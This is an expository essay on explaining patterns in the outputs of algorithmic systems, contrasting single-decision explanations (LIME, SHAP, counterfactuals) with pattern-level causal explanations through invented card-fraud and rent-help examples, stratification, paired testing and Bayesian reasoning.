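# Explaining patterns in the outputs of algorithmic systems

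## Explaining one output, a pattern of outputs and a whole model

Banks, employers, insurers and public offices use algorithmic systems to approve payments, sort job applications, set prices and work out who qualifies for help. An algorithmic system is a model plus everything else that affects its outputs, including the forms people fill in, the software that converts their answers into data, the routing, the settings and the screens on which staff read the result. The model is the part that takes in a set of values and returns a score or a category, usually after a computer has fitted it to past cases. Many models are too complicated to understand by reading them, and the research field of explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) develops ways to explain their outputs. Much of its best-known work explains one output at a time.

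People also ask about patterns of outputs. Suppose a bank screens card payments for fraud and declines a woman's payment for a £90 rail ticket from a machine at her local station in Leeds. She wants to know why the bank declined her payment. The station manager, who sees this happen to travellers every day, wants to know why it keeps happening there. The bank may have declined the woman's payment because it carried a foreign country code and was fairly large. The pattern may occur because the ticket machines came from abroad and still have their factory setting, which labels every sale as foreign. Both explanations can be true, but the woman could have a full explanation of her own refusal without knowing about the factory setting, and correcting that setting would stop most of the refusals.

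### The model and the system around it

In this invented case the fraud model works as its makers intended. It raises the score when it receives a foreign code, which is sensible when the payment really is foreign. The fault lies earlier in the process, in a machine that few people would think of as part of the bank's system, though it affects the outputs as surely as the bank's own code does. Explaining the score also doesn't fully explain the refusal, because the refusal depends on a threshold that somebody at the bank chose. With a higher threshold, the same score would lead to an approval. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (2020) separates the two tasks on similar grounds: explaining a predictive model is "not the same as explaining the decisions made with such models".

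Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022) give a more detailed account of where causes can lie in *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*. They imagine a self-driving car with debris on its camera. The software misreads a 20 km/h sign as 50 km/h, and the car speeds up, hits a bump that no sensor could have detected, and crashes into a wall. The debris changed how the software represented the road. They call the bump an "external" cause because it was necessary for the crash but did not affect that representation. XAI methods leave out external causes, they write, because these methods "only attempt to explain the AI component". The ticket machine's setting resembles the debris, since it changes what the model receives, while the bank's threshold is closer to the bump. Someone who studies only the model will find neither the setting nor the threshold, because both lie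 outside it.

The access channel, the route by which a person or program reaches the system, belongs on the same list. For instance, a benefits office's telephone line can introduce an error that its website does not.

### Explaining one output

A single-decision explanation is an account of why the system gave one particular output. The technical term is "local explanation." It is often a feature attribution, which scores each input by how much it contributed to the output.

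Suppose the bank uses a very small model that starts every payment at 10 points, then adds 0.2 points for each pound, 30 points if the country code is foreign and 10 points if the payment comes at night. The bank declines any payment that scores 50 or more. The average payment is £50, one in ten payments carries a foreign code and one in five comes at night, so the average score is 25. The woman's attempt to buy a £90 ticket, made in the daytime with a foreign code, scores 58. Feature attribution divides the 33-point difference among the inputs. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) gives the rule for a model that simply adds up weighted inputs, assuming the inputs vary independently. Each input's contribution is its weight multiplied by the difference between its value in this case and its average value.

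| Input | Average payment | This payment | Points per unit | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | £50 | £90 | 0.2 | +8 |
| Foreign country code | 0.1 | 1 | 30 | +27 |
| Night-time | 0.2 | 0 | 10 | −2 |

The contributions add up to 33, and the country code accounts for most of it.

Real models rarely just add up their inputs, and two methods made attribution practical for those that don't. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced one of them, LIME. LIME makes many altered copies of the case being explained, switching parts of the input off at random. It runs the model on every copy, gives more weight to the copies closest to the original, and fits a simple model to the results, typically a short list of inputs with weights. In the paper's example, a model predicts that a patient has flu, and LIME lists sneezing and headache as counting towards the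 prediction and the absence of fatigue as counting against it. LIME uses only the model's inputs and outputs, so it works on any model. Its explanation holds only near the case being explained, and Ribeiro and colleagues warn that inputs that matter there may not matter overall, and vice versa.

The other method is SHAP, from the same paper by Lundberg and Lee. It starts from the model's average prediction, then reveals the case's inputs one at a time and records how far each one moves the expected prediction. When inputs interact, the order matters, so SHAP averages over every possible order. These averages are called Shapley values and come from game theory, where they are used to divide a payout among players. Lundberg and Lee show that within a broad family of additive methods, which includes LIME's usual form, only this division meets three conditions. The contributions must sum to the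 output, a missing input must get nothing, and an input's share must not fall when the model changes so that the input matters at least as much as before.

Shapley values are unique only once the analyst has chosen how to "turn off" an input. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) points out that analysts can average over the input's possible values or swap in the value from a baseline case, and that these methods can give different Shapley values for the same prediction. In the card example, the foreign code gets 27 points when the payment is compared with the average payment, but zero when it is compared with an ordinary foreign payment. Even the explanation of one output therefore depends on a comparison, and the person reading the scores often does not know which one was used.

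Attribution remains the most familiar kind of single-decision explanation; *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) calls it "extremely popular", with LIME as a prominent example. But attribution explains a score, and the woman at the ticket machine wants to understand a refusal. A counterfactual explanation fits her question better because it states how the input would have had to differ for the output to change. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, illustrate it with a lender that rejects an applicant who earns £30,000 but would have approved the loan at £45,000. To find a counterfactual, one changes some of the inputs, keeps the others constant and reruns the model, looking for a small change that flips the result. The rail ticket has at least two counterfactuals, since the score would have been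 49.8, just under the threshold, at a price of £49, and 28 with a domestic country code.

Which of the two to offer depends on its purpose. Wachter and colleagues want counterfactuals to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a different one next time, and they think several varied counterfactuals are often more useful than the single nearest one. They also see an advantage in nobody having to disclose or even understand how the model works internally. But a counterfactual describes how the output depends on the inputs as recorded, and the record may be false. The woman was buying a domestic ticket, so when she is told that a domestic code would have led to an approval, she learns that something went wrong with her payment, but not what it was or whether it has happened to anyone else.

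### What a pattern is and what explains it

To say that the bank "keeps" declining payments at the station is to compare. If it declined just as many everywhere, the manager would have nothing particular to ask about. Let A be a set of uses of the system, R a reference set of other uses, and E a kind of output. A pattern exists when E has a different probability in A from its probability in R, and the difference is stable, in the sense that it would continue for as long as conditions stayed the same. Its size is

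P(E | A) − P(E | R).

Suppose the bank declines 12% of payments at the station's machines and 1% at another rail company's machines in the same towns. The pattern is then a difference of 11 percentage points.

The model doesn't have to be random for these probabilities to apply. The bank's model always gives the same score to the same payment, but the payments that arrive vary, and P(E | A) is the long-run share of them that end in a refusal. A pattern therefore depends on both the system and its users. If travellers at the station bought only cheap tickets during the day, the refusals would stop even though the wrong country code would still be there.

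The two sets can be anything that someone can describe. A is often a subgroup (sometimes called a slice), meaning the uses that share certain attribute values, such as telephone applicants with children. A pattern doesn't have to be a fault. For example, a bank may well deliberately decline more payments to online casinos. "Systematic fault" is a narrower term for an error that recurs whenever certain conditions hold. Such an error produces a pattern when those conditions are more common in A than in R.

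A pattern-level explanation identifies the factor whose change would make the difference disappear. If technicians corrected the country code on the station's machines, and the bank then declined 1 in 100 payments there from the same travellers buying the same tickets, the code would explain the pattern. In the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation, "do" marks a change that somebody makes rather than one that merely happens. The factor F explains the pattern if P(E | A, do(F = f)) falls to P(E | R), where f is the value of F in the reference set. If the correction lowered the rate only to 4 in 100, the code would account for 8 of the 11 points, and something else, perhaps the travellers' preference for expensive tickets, would account for the rest.

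The change must bring A to the level of R while leaving R where it was. Otherwise, declining every payment in the country would count as explaining the pattern, because that would also remove the difference. The explanation also depends on the choice of R. If R is another company's machines, the factory setting explains the refusals. If R is the same machines last spring, when the bank still ignored country codes on small purchases, the explanation is a rule change at the bank. If someone asks why the refusals happen without specifying a comparison, either answer is correct. Even once R is fixed, more than one factor may pass the test.

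Questions about patterns of outputs have been part of the debate on explanation from early on, sometimes without a name of their own. In *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"*, Goodman and Flaxman (2016) discuss what explanation an individual might be entitled to. Yet they suggest that any adequate explanation should at least answer questions such as whether a model is more or less likely to recommend a loan to minority applicants. Answering that question requires comparing rates between two groups of applicants, which an explanation of one applicant's refusal need not include.

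### Explaining the whole model

The usual opposite of a local explanation is a global one, but authors use "global" for different things, so it is hard to say whether the term covers patterns. In *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026), a global explanation is a second, simpler model that closely imitates the first across the whole region where people intend to use it, and a local explanation does the same within a small region around one input. *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (2026) looks for a set of input features that determines the output. If applicants with a particular income nearly always get the same decision whatever their age, income is a good local explanation for any of them; a global explanation has to do this across all possible inputs. In *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (Sunny, 2025), global explanations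 describe how a model uses its inputs on average. *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* (2025) applies the word to information about any group of inputs, even a small one.

A single term for the broad sense is still useful, so "whole-model explanation" here means a description of how a model behaves or works in general. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) assigns global methods to developers and validators, who care about general behaviour, and local ones to operators and the people whom decisions affect. The station manager is hard to place in this division, as is a customer who suspects that she belongs to a badly served group. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) similarly separates explanations of the decision mechanism from explanations of an instance, and adds that only the mechanism can be explained before the system has made a decision. Patterns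 complicate this a little, because someone who knows the mechanism can predict them in advance, but only with a good idea of what people will use the system for and what form those uses will take.

Jacovi and colleagues argue that the term "model-level explanation" is used in the literature for explanations of two different things. One is the model itself, as the product of the process that made it. Researchers who work out what the parts of a neural network do are explaining the model in this sense, and the implied contrast is with a different model that another process would have produced. The other is the model's behaviour aggregated over many instances. Their example is a model that does well on a task by exploiting a shortcut, a superficial trait that happens to go with the right answer in the test material. Here the contrast is between instances with the trait and instances without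 it, for the same model. They therefore consider the term ambiguous and a poor guide to what a reader will take from an explanation.

The criticism seems right, and their second sense comes close to a pattern, since it compares two sets of instances that get different results from one model. But it leaves out the rest of the system. The contrast shows that the model reacts to a certain trait, but not why the instances on one side have that trait, which was all the manager was asking in the card case. The bank could publish all the weights in its four-line model, which would be a complete explanation of the whole model. A reader could then calculate the score of any payment but still wouldn't know that the ticket machines send the wrong code.

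Jacovi and colleagues also object to the label "local", because people generalise from an explanation of one decision. The woman who hears that a foreign code led to the refusal may wrongly conclude that the bank turns down foreign payments, when a £40 foreign purchase in the daytime scores only 48.

A collection of single-decision explanations can partly reveal a pattern. Ribeiro and colleagues propose showing users a varied selection of explained cases to give a view of the whole model, and they describe a classifier for which one explained case was already revealing. The classifier sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out messages. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. One explanation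 exposed a fault affecting many outputs because the cause was among the model's inputs and was obviously irrelevant to the topic. In the card case, averaging the attributions over the station's payments would likewise show the country code adding 27 points each time, whereas it subtracts 3 at the other company's machines, where all payments carry a domestic code. An analyst who made that comparison would know which input to suspect but would still have to trace it to the factory setting.

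### Types, tokens and regularities

Philosophers distinguish a token, which is a particular thing or event, from a type, which is a kind. Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020) apply this distinction to algorithms in *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*. A token-level explanation links particular events, such as a specific country code and a specific refusal. A type-level explanation, the kind they seek, links variables, such as country codes and refusals in general. Following the philosopher James Woodward, they hold that X helps to explain Y if, under suitable background conditions, some intervention on X would change the distribution of Y. Factors that meet this condition are difference-makers. Counterfactual explanations based on the smallest change to one input are token-level, so Sani and colleagues distinguish them from their own project.

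They insist on interventions because importance scores can pick up mere association, and two things may go together because a third, called a confounder, influences both. For example, the misconfigured ticket machines might stand mostly at large stations, where travellers also buy more expensive tickets. Station size would then influence both the suspected cause and the refusals, and part of the machines' apparent effect would really be an effect of price. Sani and colleagues therefore use algorithms that search for causal structure while allowing for unmeasured confounders.

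A common measure of a type-level effect is the average causal effect, which is the difference in the expected outcome when somebody sets X to one value rather than another. For payments at the station, a foreign code leads to 12 refusals per hundred and a domestic code to 1, so the effect of a foreign code is 11 percentage points. This equals the size of the pattern, as it should if the code fully explains it.

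Still, a type-level cause does not always explain a pattern. To explain one, a factor must affect the output and also differ between the two sets. The amount of a payment affects refusals, because raising it raises the score everywhere. But if travellers spend the same at both companies' machines, the amount explains none of the difference between them. The explanation of a pattern also need not apply to every case within it. The wrong code explains why the station has so many refusals, but of the 12 in each hundred, it does not explain the one that would have happened anyway, perhaps for a £250 ticket that scores 60 even with a domestic code.

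The distinction between explaining one event and explaining a pattern also applies outside computing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* describes theories of explanation as concerned with why things happen, whether those things are particular events or regularities. Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim, whose 1948 paper set the terms for much of the later debate, meant their account to cover both. For example, the law of refraction helps explain why the oars of a rowing boat look bent on a particular afternoon, but explaining why light obeys that law requires something more basic. Mattioli, Cinà and Pelillo (2024), in *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens*, list individual events, general laws and statistical regularities among the phenomena that may call for explanation. The pattern of refusals at the station is a statistical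 regularity, though a very local one that a technician could end in an afternoon.

### Coincidences, single users and faults that affect everyone

The definition of a pattern refers to probabilities, but people see only frequencies. A bank might decline four of a bakery's hundred card payments in one week, when the usual rate is one in a hundred, leading the owner to suspect the card reader. If every payment independently has a 1% chance of refusal, about eighteen in a thousand shops with a hundred payments each will see four or more refusals in a given week with nothing wrong. In that case, each of the bakery's refusals has its own explanation, such as a large cake order or a foreign card, and nothing further about the bakery connects them. The probability of refusal was the same there as elsewhere, so under the definition there was no pattern to explain.

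Hempel's standard example of an accidental truth has the same structure. If every member of the Greensbury School Board in 1964 was bald, that generalisation cannot explain why any one member was bald, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, whereas the law that gases expand when heated under constant pressure can help to explain why a particular gas expanded. Philosophers have not settled what separates accidents from laws in general. For the bakery, a rougher test is enough, which is to wait and see whether the pattern continues, since a coincidence has no tendency to do so. Waiting can do harm when the outputs have more serious consequences, and a short run of refusals will often not be enough to show whether the pattern is a coincidence.

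Patterns can also occur within one person's use of a system. For example, a commuter's card might fail on many Monday mornings and hardly ever at other times. A and R must contain different uses, but not necessarily different people, so her Monday payments can form one set and her remaining payments the other. The explanation might be that she buys a weekly ticket from a machine on Mondays and coffee on other days. The type and token distinction therefore doesn't depend on how many people an output affects, since her refusals are part of one person's history and also form a repeatable difference.

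However, her evidence is weaker than the count suggests. Five refusals on five Mondays would be extremely unlikely if each had an independent 1% chance, but a bank may well treat a recent refusal as a warning sign, in which case the first made the second more likely. And if she only uses her card at the station, all her payments fall in the affected set, so she has no reference set of her own and may assume the bank treats everybody this way.

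A fault that affects everybody is the hardest case for a definition based on comparison. Suppose someone at the bank mistakenly sets the threshold to 30 for every shop and channel. The bank then refuses many more payments, but no group of current customers escapes the fault, so comparing customers with one another will point to the wrong causes. It will show that the bank declines large, night-time and foreign payments, because those are nearest the threshold. Epidemiologists face the same problem. Rose (1985), in *Sick individuals and sick populations*, separates the causes of individual cases from the causes of a population's rate of disease. He argues that when everyone in a population has the same exposure to a necessary cause, studies within that population will miss it and "only identify markers of susceptibility". Marmot (2001), in *Economic and social determinants of disease*, gives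 the standard example that if everybody had smoked the same amount for equally long, smoking would play no part in determining who got lung cancer, and researchers would need a second population with low rates of smoking to detect its effect.

The remedy is to take the reference set from elsewhere, such as last month's payments or another bank's. Marmot notes that researchers distrust comparisons between whole populations, because the people who fall ill in the high-smoking population may not be the smokers. In a comparison between months or banks, much else may differ besides the threshold. Unlike epidemiologists, a bank can also run the same payments through the system again with the threshold back at 50 and count the refusals. Jacovi and colleagues call a contrast with something that happened "bifactual" and a contrast with something that did not "counterfactual", so the rerun is counterfactual.

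If the threshold has been 30 since the bank opened, and no other bank is similar enough to compare, the rerun may be the only reference available. The definition then has to be broadened to include a set of uses that never took place. That seems acceptable if somebody specifies the set by naming the payments and the setting to change. A standard such as "a bank should decline no more than 1% of honest payments" is not a substitute, because it can establish that the rate is too high but not what to change.

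The choice of comparison affects what people do next. Marmot gives the example of villages with and without clean water. Studying why only some children in a village fall ill may lead to advice to boil the water, while studying why one village has more illness than another may lead to a new water supply. In the bank example, customers who compared their own refusals would learn to make small purchases before dark.

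## A worked example: a fault that depends on how people apply

A council office decides who qualifies for help with rent. The office and all its figures are invented. People apply through a form on a website or by telephone, where a clerk reads questions from a script and types the answers into the same database that the form uses. A program then compares each applicant's income with a limit that rises with the number of dependants (children or adults the applicant supports). The website form asks about dependants, but the telephone script doesn't. Because that field in the database can't be empty, it defaults to zero for people who apply by telephone.

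Say the limit is £1,500 a month for someone with no dependants, plus £300 for each dependant. A woman with two children who earns £1,900 a month applies by telephone. Her limit should be £2,100, so she qualifies, but the program uses £1,500 and the office turns her down. The office tells her that her income is too high for her recorded household, and that it would have approved an income of £1,500 or less. Both statements are true. The second is a counterfactual explanation of the kind Wachter and colleagues recommend. If she takes it as advice, she will cut her hours to get money she was already entitled to.

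The zero may have looked sensible to whoever chose it. Williams's *Zero/Missing*, part of a guide to data mining, calls it "a reasonable assumption" that a family has no children if nobody recorded the number. Guidance from the University of California, Santa Barbara (UCSB, 2023) warns researchers never to replace missing values with zero, because nobody can then tell them from true zeros. The office's database has this problem, since a caller with two children has the same entry as a caller with none. A manager who searches it for gaps won't find any.

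### Comparing the two channels

Suppose 10,000 people apply in a year and all of them qualify, so every rejection among them is a mistake. An auditor interviews them afterwards, finds out how many dependants each really has, and counts the mistakes.

| Applicants | Wrong rejections by website | Wrong rejections by telephone | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| With dependants | 160 of 3,200 (5%) | 340 of 800 (42.5%) | 8.5 |
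| Without dependants | 240 of 4,800 (5%) | 60 of 1,200 (5%) | 1 |
| All | 400 of 8,000 (5%) | 400 of 2,000 (20%) | 4 |

The office makes 400 mistakes in each channel, so a manager who only counted complaints might see no difference between them. The mistake rate is 20% by telephone and 5% in the other channel because far fewer people telephone. The size of the pattern is the difference between these rates, 15 percentage points, which epidemiologists call the risk difference. The risk ratio is the probability of an outcome in one group divided by its probability in another, which here is 4.

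The textbook *Causal Inference* (2024) explains why people need both measures. If 3 in a million people fall ill with a treatment and 1 in a million without it, the ratio is 3, but the treatment adds only two cases per million. The ratio shows how many times higher the risk is, and the difference shows how many extra cases there are. For callers with dependants, both the ratio (8.5) and the difference (37.5 points, or 300 of the 800 callers) are large. If the effect is causal, moving eight such callers to the website would on average prevent three wrong rejections.

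The overall ratio of 4 is an average of 8.5 for the 40% of callers who have dependants and 1 for the 60% who don't, so it doesn't describe anyone's risk and would change if that mix changed. Epidemiologists call it effect modification when the size of an effect varies with another factor, as *A counterfactual approach to bias and effect modification* explains. Here that factor is whether a caller has dependants, which is also the best clue to the cause.

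The fault must affect callers only when they have dependants. A general problem with telephone applications would also affect callers without dependants, but their error rate is the same as on the website. This rules out bad lines, clerks who mishear people's incomes, and the kind of failure that *Due Process on Hold* (2026) describes, in which half of all applicants for US food aid in one month of 2023 were denied for not completing an interview that the system had given them no reasonable chance to have. Dependants alone can't be the cause either, because website applicants with dependants do no worse than those without. A default of zero dependants on telephone applications would produce this pattern, since it is correct for 1,200 of the callers and wrong for the other 800.

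It also explains why the office still approves most callers with dependants. A wrong zero changes the result only for people whose income falls between the limit for one person and the limit for their real household. Someone with two children and £1,200 a month qualifies either way.

The table doesn't prove that the script causes the errors. Clerks might ask about dependants and then type the answer in the wrong box, which would produce the same figures. But the table does show which part of the telephone process to check, and reading the script takes a minute. If correcting the script reduced the rate of wrong rejections among callers with dependants to 5%, the office would wrongly reject 100 of its 2,000 callers, the same rate as on the website. The missing question would then meet the definition of a pattern-level explanation. It would account for 300 of the 400 wrong rejections by telephone,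 and the other 100 would have ordinary causes such as a mistyped income.

The auditor could not have made this table from the office's own records, because they list every caller as having zero dependants. She could only have compared the 2,000 callers with the 4,800 website applicants who had no dependants, and found error rates of 20% for the callers and 5% for the website applicants. She might still have noticed that, according to the records, none of the 2,000 callers had a child.

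### Whether age is the cause

A charity for older people looks at the same 10,000 applications and finds that the office wrongly rejects 12.5% of applicants over 65 but only 6.9% of the rest. The charity suspects that the program handles pensions badly. The auditor splits the figures by channel.

| Applicants | Wrong rejections by website | Wrong rejections by telephone | Both channels |
|---|---|---|---|
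| Over 65 | 50 of 1,000 (5%) | 200 of 1,000 (20%) | 250 of 2,000 (12.5%) |
| 65 or under | 350 of 7,000 (5%) | 200 of 1,000 (20%) | 550 of 8,000 (6.9%) |

Within each channel, age makes no difference. Over-65s do worse overall because half of them telephone, compared with one in eight of the others.

In this method, called stratification, an analyst divides the cases into groups that are alike in one respect and makes the comparison within each group. The same table also shows that age doesn't account for the difference between channels, because the telephone's error rate is four times the website's in both age groups. Age could have been a confounder that made the telephone look worse than it was if older people both telephoned more and had more errors whichever channel they used.

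If being older leads people to telephone, age still raises their risk of a wrong rejection, though indirectly. The channel is then a mediator, a step on the path from a cause to its effect. *Regression adjustment for causal inference* warns against holding a mediator fixed when the aim is to measure a total effect. For example, exercise may lower blood sugar partly by reducing weight, and an analyst who compares only people of the same weight will miss that part of the benefit. The housing table rules out only that the office treats two callers differently because one is older.

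*Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, 2021) applies US legal terms for these two situations to algorithms. Disparate treatment means taking a protected characteristic such as race or gender into account, and disparate impact means that groups fare differently even though the process relies only on seemingly harmless variables. With respect to age, the office shows disparate impact without disparate treatment. The charity is right that older people are worse off but wrong about the cause. Rewriting the rules on pensions would not help them, but adding one question to the script would bring both age groups to 5%.

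Holding the channel fixed can also mislead. Tomova, Silverwood and colleagues (2026), in *How can the use of different modes of survey data collection introduce bias?*, separate the effect of a channel on people's answers from differences in who uses it. For instance, younger people and people with more education are more likely to answer a survey online. When several traits influence the choice of channel, comparing people within one channel can create a false association or hide a real one. Suppose people who struggle with reading tend to apply by telephone and also make more mistakes when they apply. Younger callers might then be mostly poor readers, while many older callers just prefer the telephone. If older applicants are really at a disadvantage, the younger callers' extra mistakes could hide it.

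The rates in the office's figures match exactly in both channels, so a hidden effect of this kind would have to cancel out a real effect of age in each one. That is unlikely, but the table can't exclude it. Submitting the same application with two different dates of birth would test for an age effect directly.

The auditor could also check other factors, such as sex, district or type of income, but each one multiplies the number of groups. *Core concepts in statistics and research methods. Part 2* gives a medical example in which allowing for sex, smoking and body mass index already requires 36 groups. The groups soon become too small to give reliable results, which is one reason analysts have automated the search.

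### Sending the same applications through both channels

So far the auditor has only observed people who chose their own channel. Callers with dependants may differ from website applicants with dependants in ways that nobody recorded. Perhaps more of the callers have irregular wages, which the program handles badly. Such confounding can even reverse a result. In an example from *Causal Inference*, aspirin halves the risk of death but looks harmful, because doctors mostly prescribe it to patients with bad hearts.

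So the auditor intervenes by drawing up 200 qualifying applications from households with dependants and having staff submit each one twice, once on the website and once by telephone. The office wrongly rejects 10 of the website applications and 85 of the telephone ones. These are the same rates as in the table, 5% and 42.5%, but now the households are identical in both channels.

Fair-housing groups in the United States have used this method, called paired testing, since the 1960s to investigate discrimination. *Paired Testing and the Housing Discrimination Studies* (2014), from the US Department of Housing and Urban Development, describes how it works. Two testers pose as home-seekers with equivalent finances but differ in the characteristic under test, such as race. Each approaches the same landlord or agent, and the researchers compare how they fared.

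Ross (2002), in *Paired Testing and the 2000 Housing Discrimination Survey*, explains why this can reveal more than records of real transactions. In those records, unobserved traits may affect both how people approach the market and how agents treat them. In a test, the researchers assign the testers' incomes, family circumstances and method of approach, which removes self-selection. Pairing also makes chance a less likely explanation for a difference in treatment than it would be for two unmatched people, because testers with the same circumstances will usually receive the same treatment.

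Paired testing suits comparisons between application channels even better than comparisons by race. HUD notes that researchers can't randomly assign a tester's race, so two testers may always differ in some other way that matters. But an auditor can send exactly the same application through either channel. According to Vecchione and colleagues, audit studies rest on the premise that if candidates differ in only one respect and decision makers treat them differently, "nothing else could explain the difference". The 200 applications come close to meeting that condition, provided the auditor varies which channel goes first and the clerks don't know about the test.

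Ross distinguishes a gross measure from a net one. The gross measure is the share of tests in which the white tester did better. The net measure subtracts the share in which the minority tester did better, on the assumption that those cases reflect chance events during the visit that could have favoured either tester. In a 1989 national study of housing, Black and white testers asked whether an advertised flat was available. The gross measure for the agents' answers was 17.2%, but the net measure was 5.5%.

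At the housing office, 85 of the 200 applications were rejected by telephone and 10 on the website, so the net figure is 75. The gross figure depends on how many applications failed in both channels. If all 10 that failed on the website also failed by telephone, the website did better in 75 cases and the telephone in none. If no application failed in both, the website did better in 85 cases and the telephone in 10. The office therefore rejected by telephone at least 75 applications that it approved on the website. Even with no overlap, if each of the 95 disagreements were equally likely to favour either channel, a split this lopsided would occur less than once in a million billion tests.

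Some systems give different outputs when the same person asks the same thing twice, so a single pair of results can exaggerate the effect of the channel. Ross describes a remedy, the sandwich test, which uses two white testers and one minority tester. Race can't explain a difference between the two white testers, so the frequency of such differences shows how much of the variation is accidental. In *Challenges of Auditing*, Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026) built a similar check into a study of health advice. They put 50 patients' questions to OpenAI's GPT models three times through the ChatGPT website and three times through the developer interface. With one of the models, GPT-5.4, two answers to the same question from the same channel shared only about 17 to 18% of the web pages they cited, compared with 10.9% for answers from different channels. The channel had an effect, but most of the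 disagreement would have occurred without it. The housing auditor can check for this by submitting each application to the website twice.

A paired test can show that the channel matters without showing why. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent identical questions to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through their websites and developer interfaces, within seconds of each other. Accuracy was on average 3.4 percentage points higher through the developer interface. The researchers then changed the settings that outsiders can control, including the hidden instructions that a chat website adds to each question, but this did not reliably close the gap. They also could not be certain that both channels used the same version of a model, because the companies don't disclose it.

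The housing auditor is in a better position because she can change the system. She adds a question about dependants to the script and has staff resubmit the 200 applications by telephone. If the wrong rejections fall from 85 to about 10, she has traced the fault to the missing question, not just to the telephone channel.

The table remains useful after the test, since it shows that about 300 real people lost support because of the fault, which 200 made-up applications can't show. Ross cautions that testers may not behave like ordinary customers, and that could have happened here. Real callers might mention their children without being asked, and a helpful clerk might record them. Testers who answered only the scripted questions would then have made applying by telephone look worse than it is. The test and the table agree closely, which suggests that this rarely happens. But neither source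 includes people who gave up while waiting for a clerk.

### What one case can tell, and what three can

Most people who encounter such a fault have neither a table nor a test. In *Exposing Error in Poverty Management Technology*, Escher and Banovic (2020) studied online tools that predict whether US households qualify for benefits, and found that errors are hard to detect because they "surface one at a time". They point out that each household supplies a single example, which leaves the extent of the problem unknown. But one example is still some evidence, and probability theory gives a way to work out how much.

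Suppose an inspector starts with a 1% suspicion that the telephone line has this fault. From all the callers who have dependants and qualify, she picks one at random, and discovers that the office rejected her. The chance of that is 42.5% if the fault exists. If it doesn't, the chance is 5%, as on the website. Bayes' rule tells her to multiply the odds of a fault by the ratio of these two chances, which is 8.5. The odds were 1 to 99 and become 8.5 to 99, so the probability is now

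8.5 / (8.5 + 99) ≈ 8%.

That is eight times her original suspicion, but she should still think an ordinary mistake much more likely. If she picks three callers and the office wrongly rejected all of them, she multiplies the odds by 8.5 three times. They become about 614 to 99, a probability of about 86%.

Three out of three would be a lucky draw, though, even for an inspector who was right about the fault. These are the possible results:

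| Wrong rejections among three callers | Chance of this result if the fault exists | Probability of the fault afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 42% | 3% |
| 2 | 31% | 31% |
| 3 | 8% | 86% |

The most likely result is one wrong rejection, which would leave her with a probability of 3%, lower than if she had stopped after a single bad case. Three callers are too few for a reliable answer. With twenty callers, eight wrong rejections would raise the probability above 99%.

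The calculation assumes that the inspector chose the callers before she knew their outcomes. If the woman with two children complains to her, the rejection is expected, since people don't complain about approvals. The inspector learns only that one wrongly rejected caller has dependants. That would be true of 85% of wrongly rejected callers if the fault existed and 40% if it didn't, so her suspicion should rise from 1% to about 2%. This assumes that callers with dependants are no more likely to complain than others. Three complaints about the same clerk would be weaker evidence of the fault than three unrelated ones, because the clerk might be the cause.

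She also needs to have thought of this fault. She can use the calculation to decide how far to believe a hypothesis she already has, but not to find one. The letter to the woman doesn't suggest one either, as it mentions only her income and an unspecified household.

### If the letter prints the recorded household

In a variant of this example, the script, the program and the decision stay the same, but the office prints the household details it used to make the decision, including the line "dependants: 0".

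The woman has two children, so she knows the record is wrong, and she remembers that the clerk never asked about children. He seemed to be reading from a script, so she can guess, without seeing anyone else's letter, that other callers hear the same questions and that the parents among them also have zero children on file.

Some real notices include this kind of detail. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) reproduces a hearing decision about a man in San Diego. The county had moved to stop his food benefits and told him that his income exceeded the maximum for a one-person household. His household was in fact one person, and the hearing upheld the county's decision. A parent who received the same notice would have known to dispute the household size.

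The inspector can calculate how much the extra line on the letter should raise her suspicion. Suppose that without the fault, a clerk's slip would lead to a wrong rejection with a false zero for only 1 in 1,000 callers who have dependants and qualify. With the fault, this happens to 42.5% of them. If she picks one such caller at random and finds a wrong rejection with "dependants: 0" on the letter, she multiplies the odds of a fault by 425 instead of 8.5. Her suspicion rises from 1% to about 81%, nearly as high as after three wrong rejections out of three with the original letter. It would rise further if the caller remembered that nobody asked about children, and the inspector could then ask the office for a copy of the script.

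## Why explanations of single decisions can miss the cause

The housing office's original letter to the woman with two children was accurate, but she could not have worked out from it that the telephone script was missing a question. The general argument behind this example has three premises.

1. An explanation of a single decision contains only factors that somebody has supplied, and compares the case only with alternatives that somebody has chosen.
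2. Some causes are not among those factors, or do not vary for the person concerned, or are one of several causes that would each have been enough.
3. Such causes show up when someone compares cases that differ in them.

If all three are true, an office can explain each of its decisions correctly and still miss a cause that a comparison would reveal. The argument does not establish how often this happens.

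### Factors and alternatives

Haslanger (2015), in *What is a (Social) Structural Explanation?*, treats explanations as answers to questions and argues that the question determines which alternatives the answer has to rule out. In an example she takes from the philosopher Alan Garfinkel, a teacher decides before an exam to give one A, 24 Bs and 25 Cs. Mary writes an original and thoughtful paper and gets the A. The quality of her paper doesn't fully explain her grade, because if ten students had written such papers, nine of them still wouldn't have gotten an A. Mary got the A because her paper was the best. But only one student got an A because the teacher had decided to give only one, and comparing Mary's paper with a classmate's wouldn't reveal that decision.

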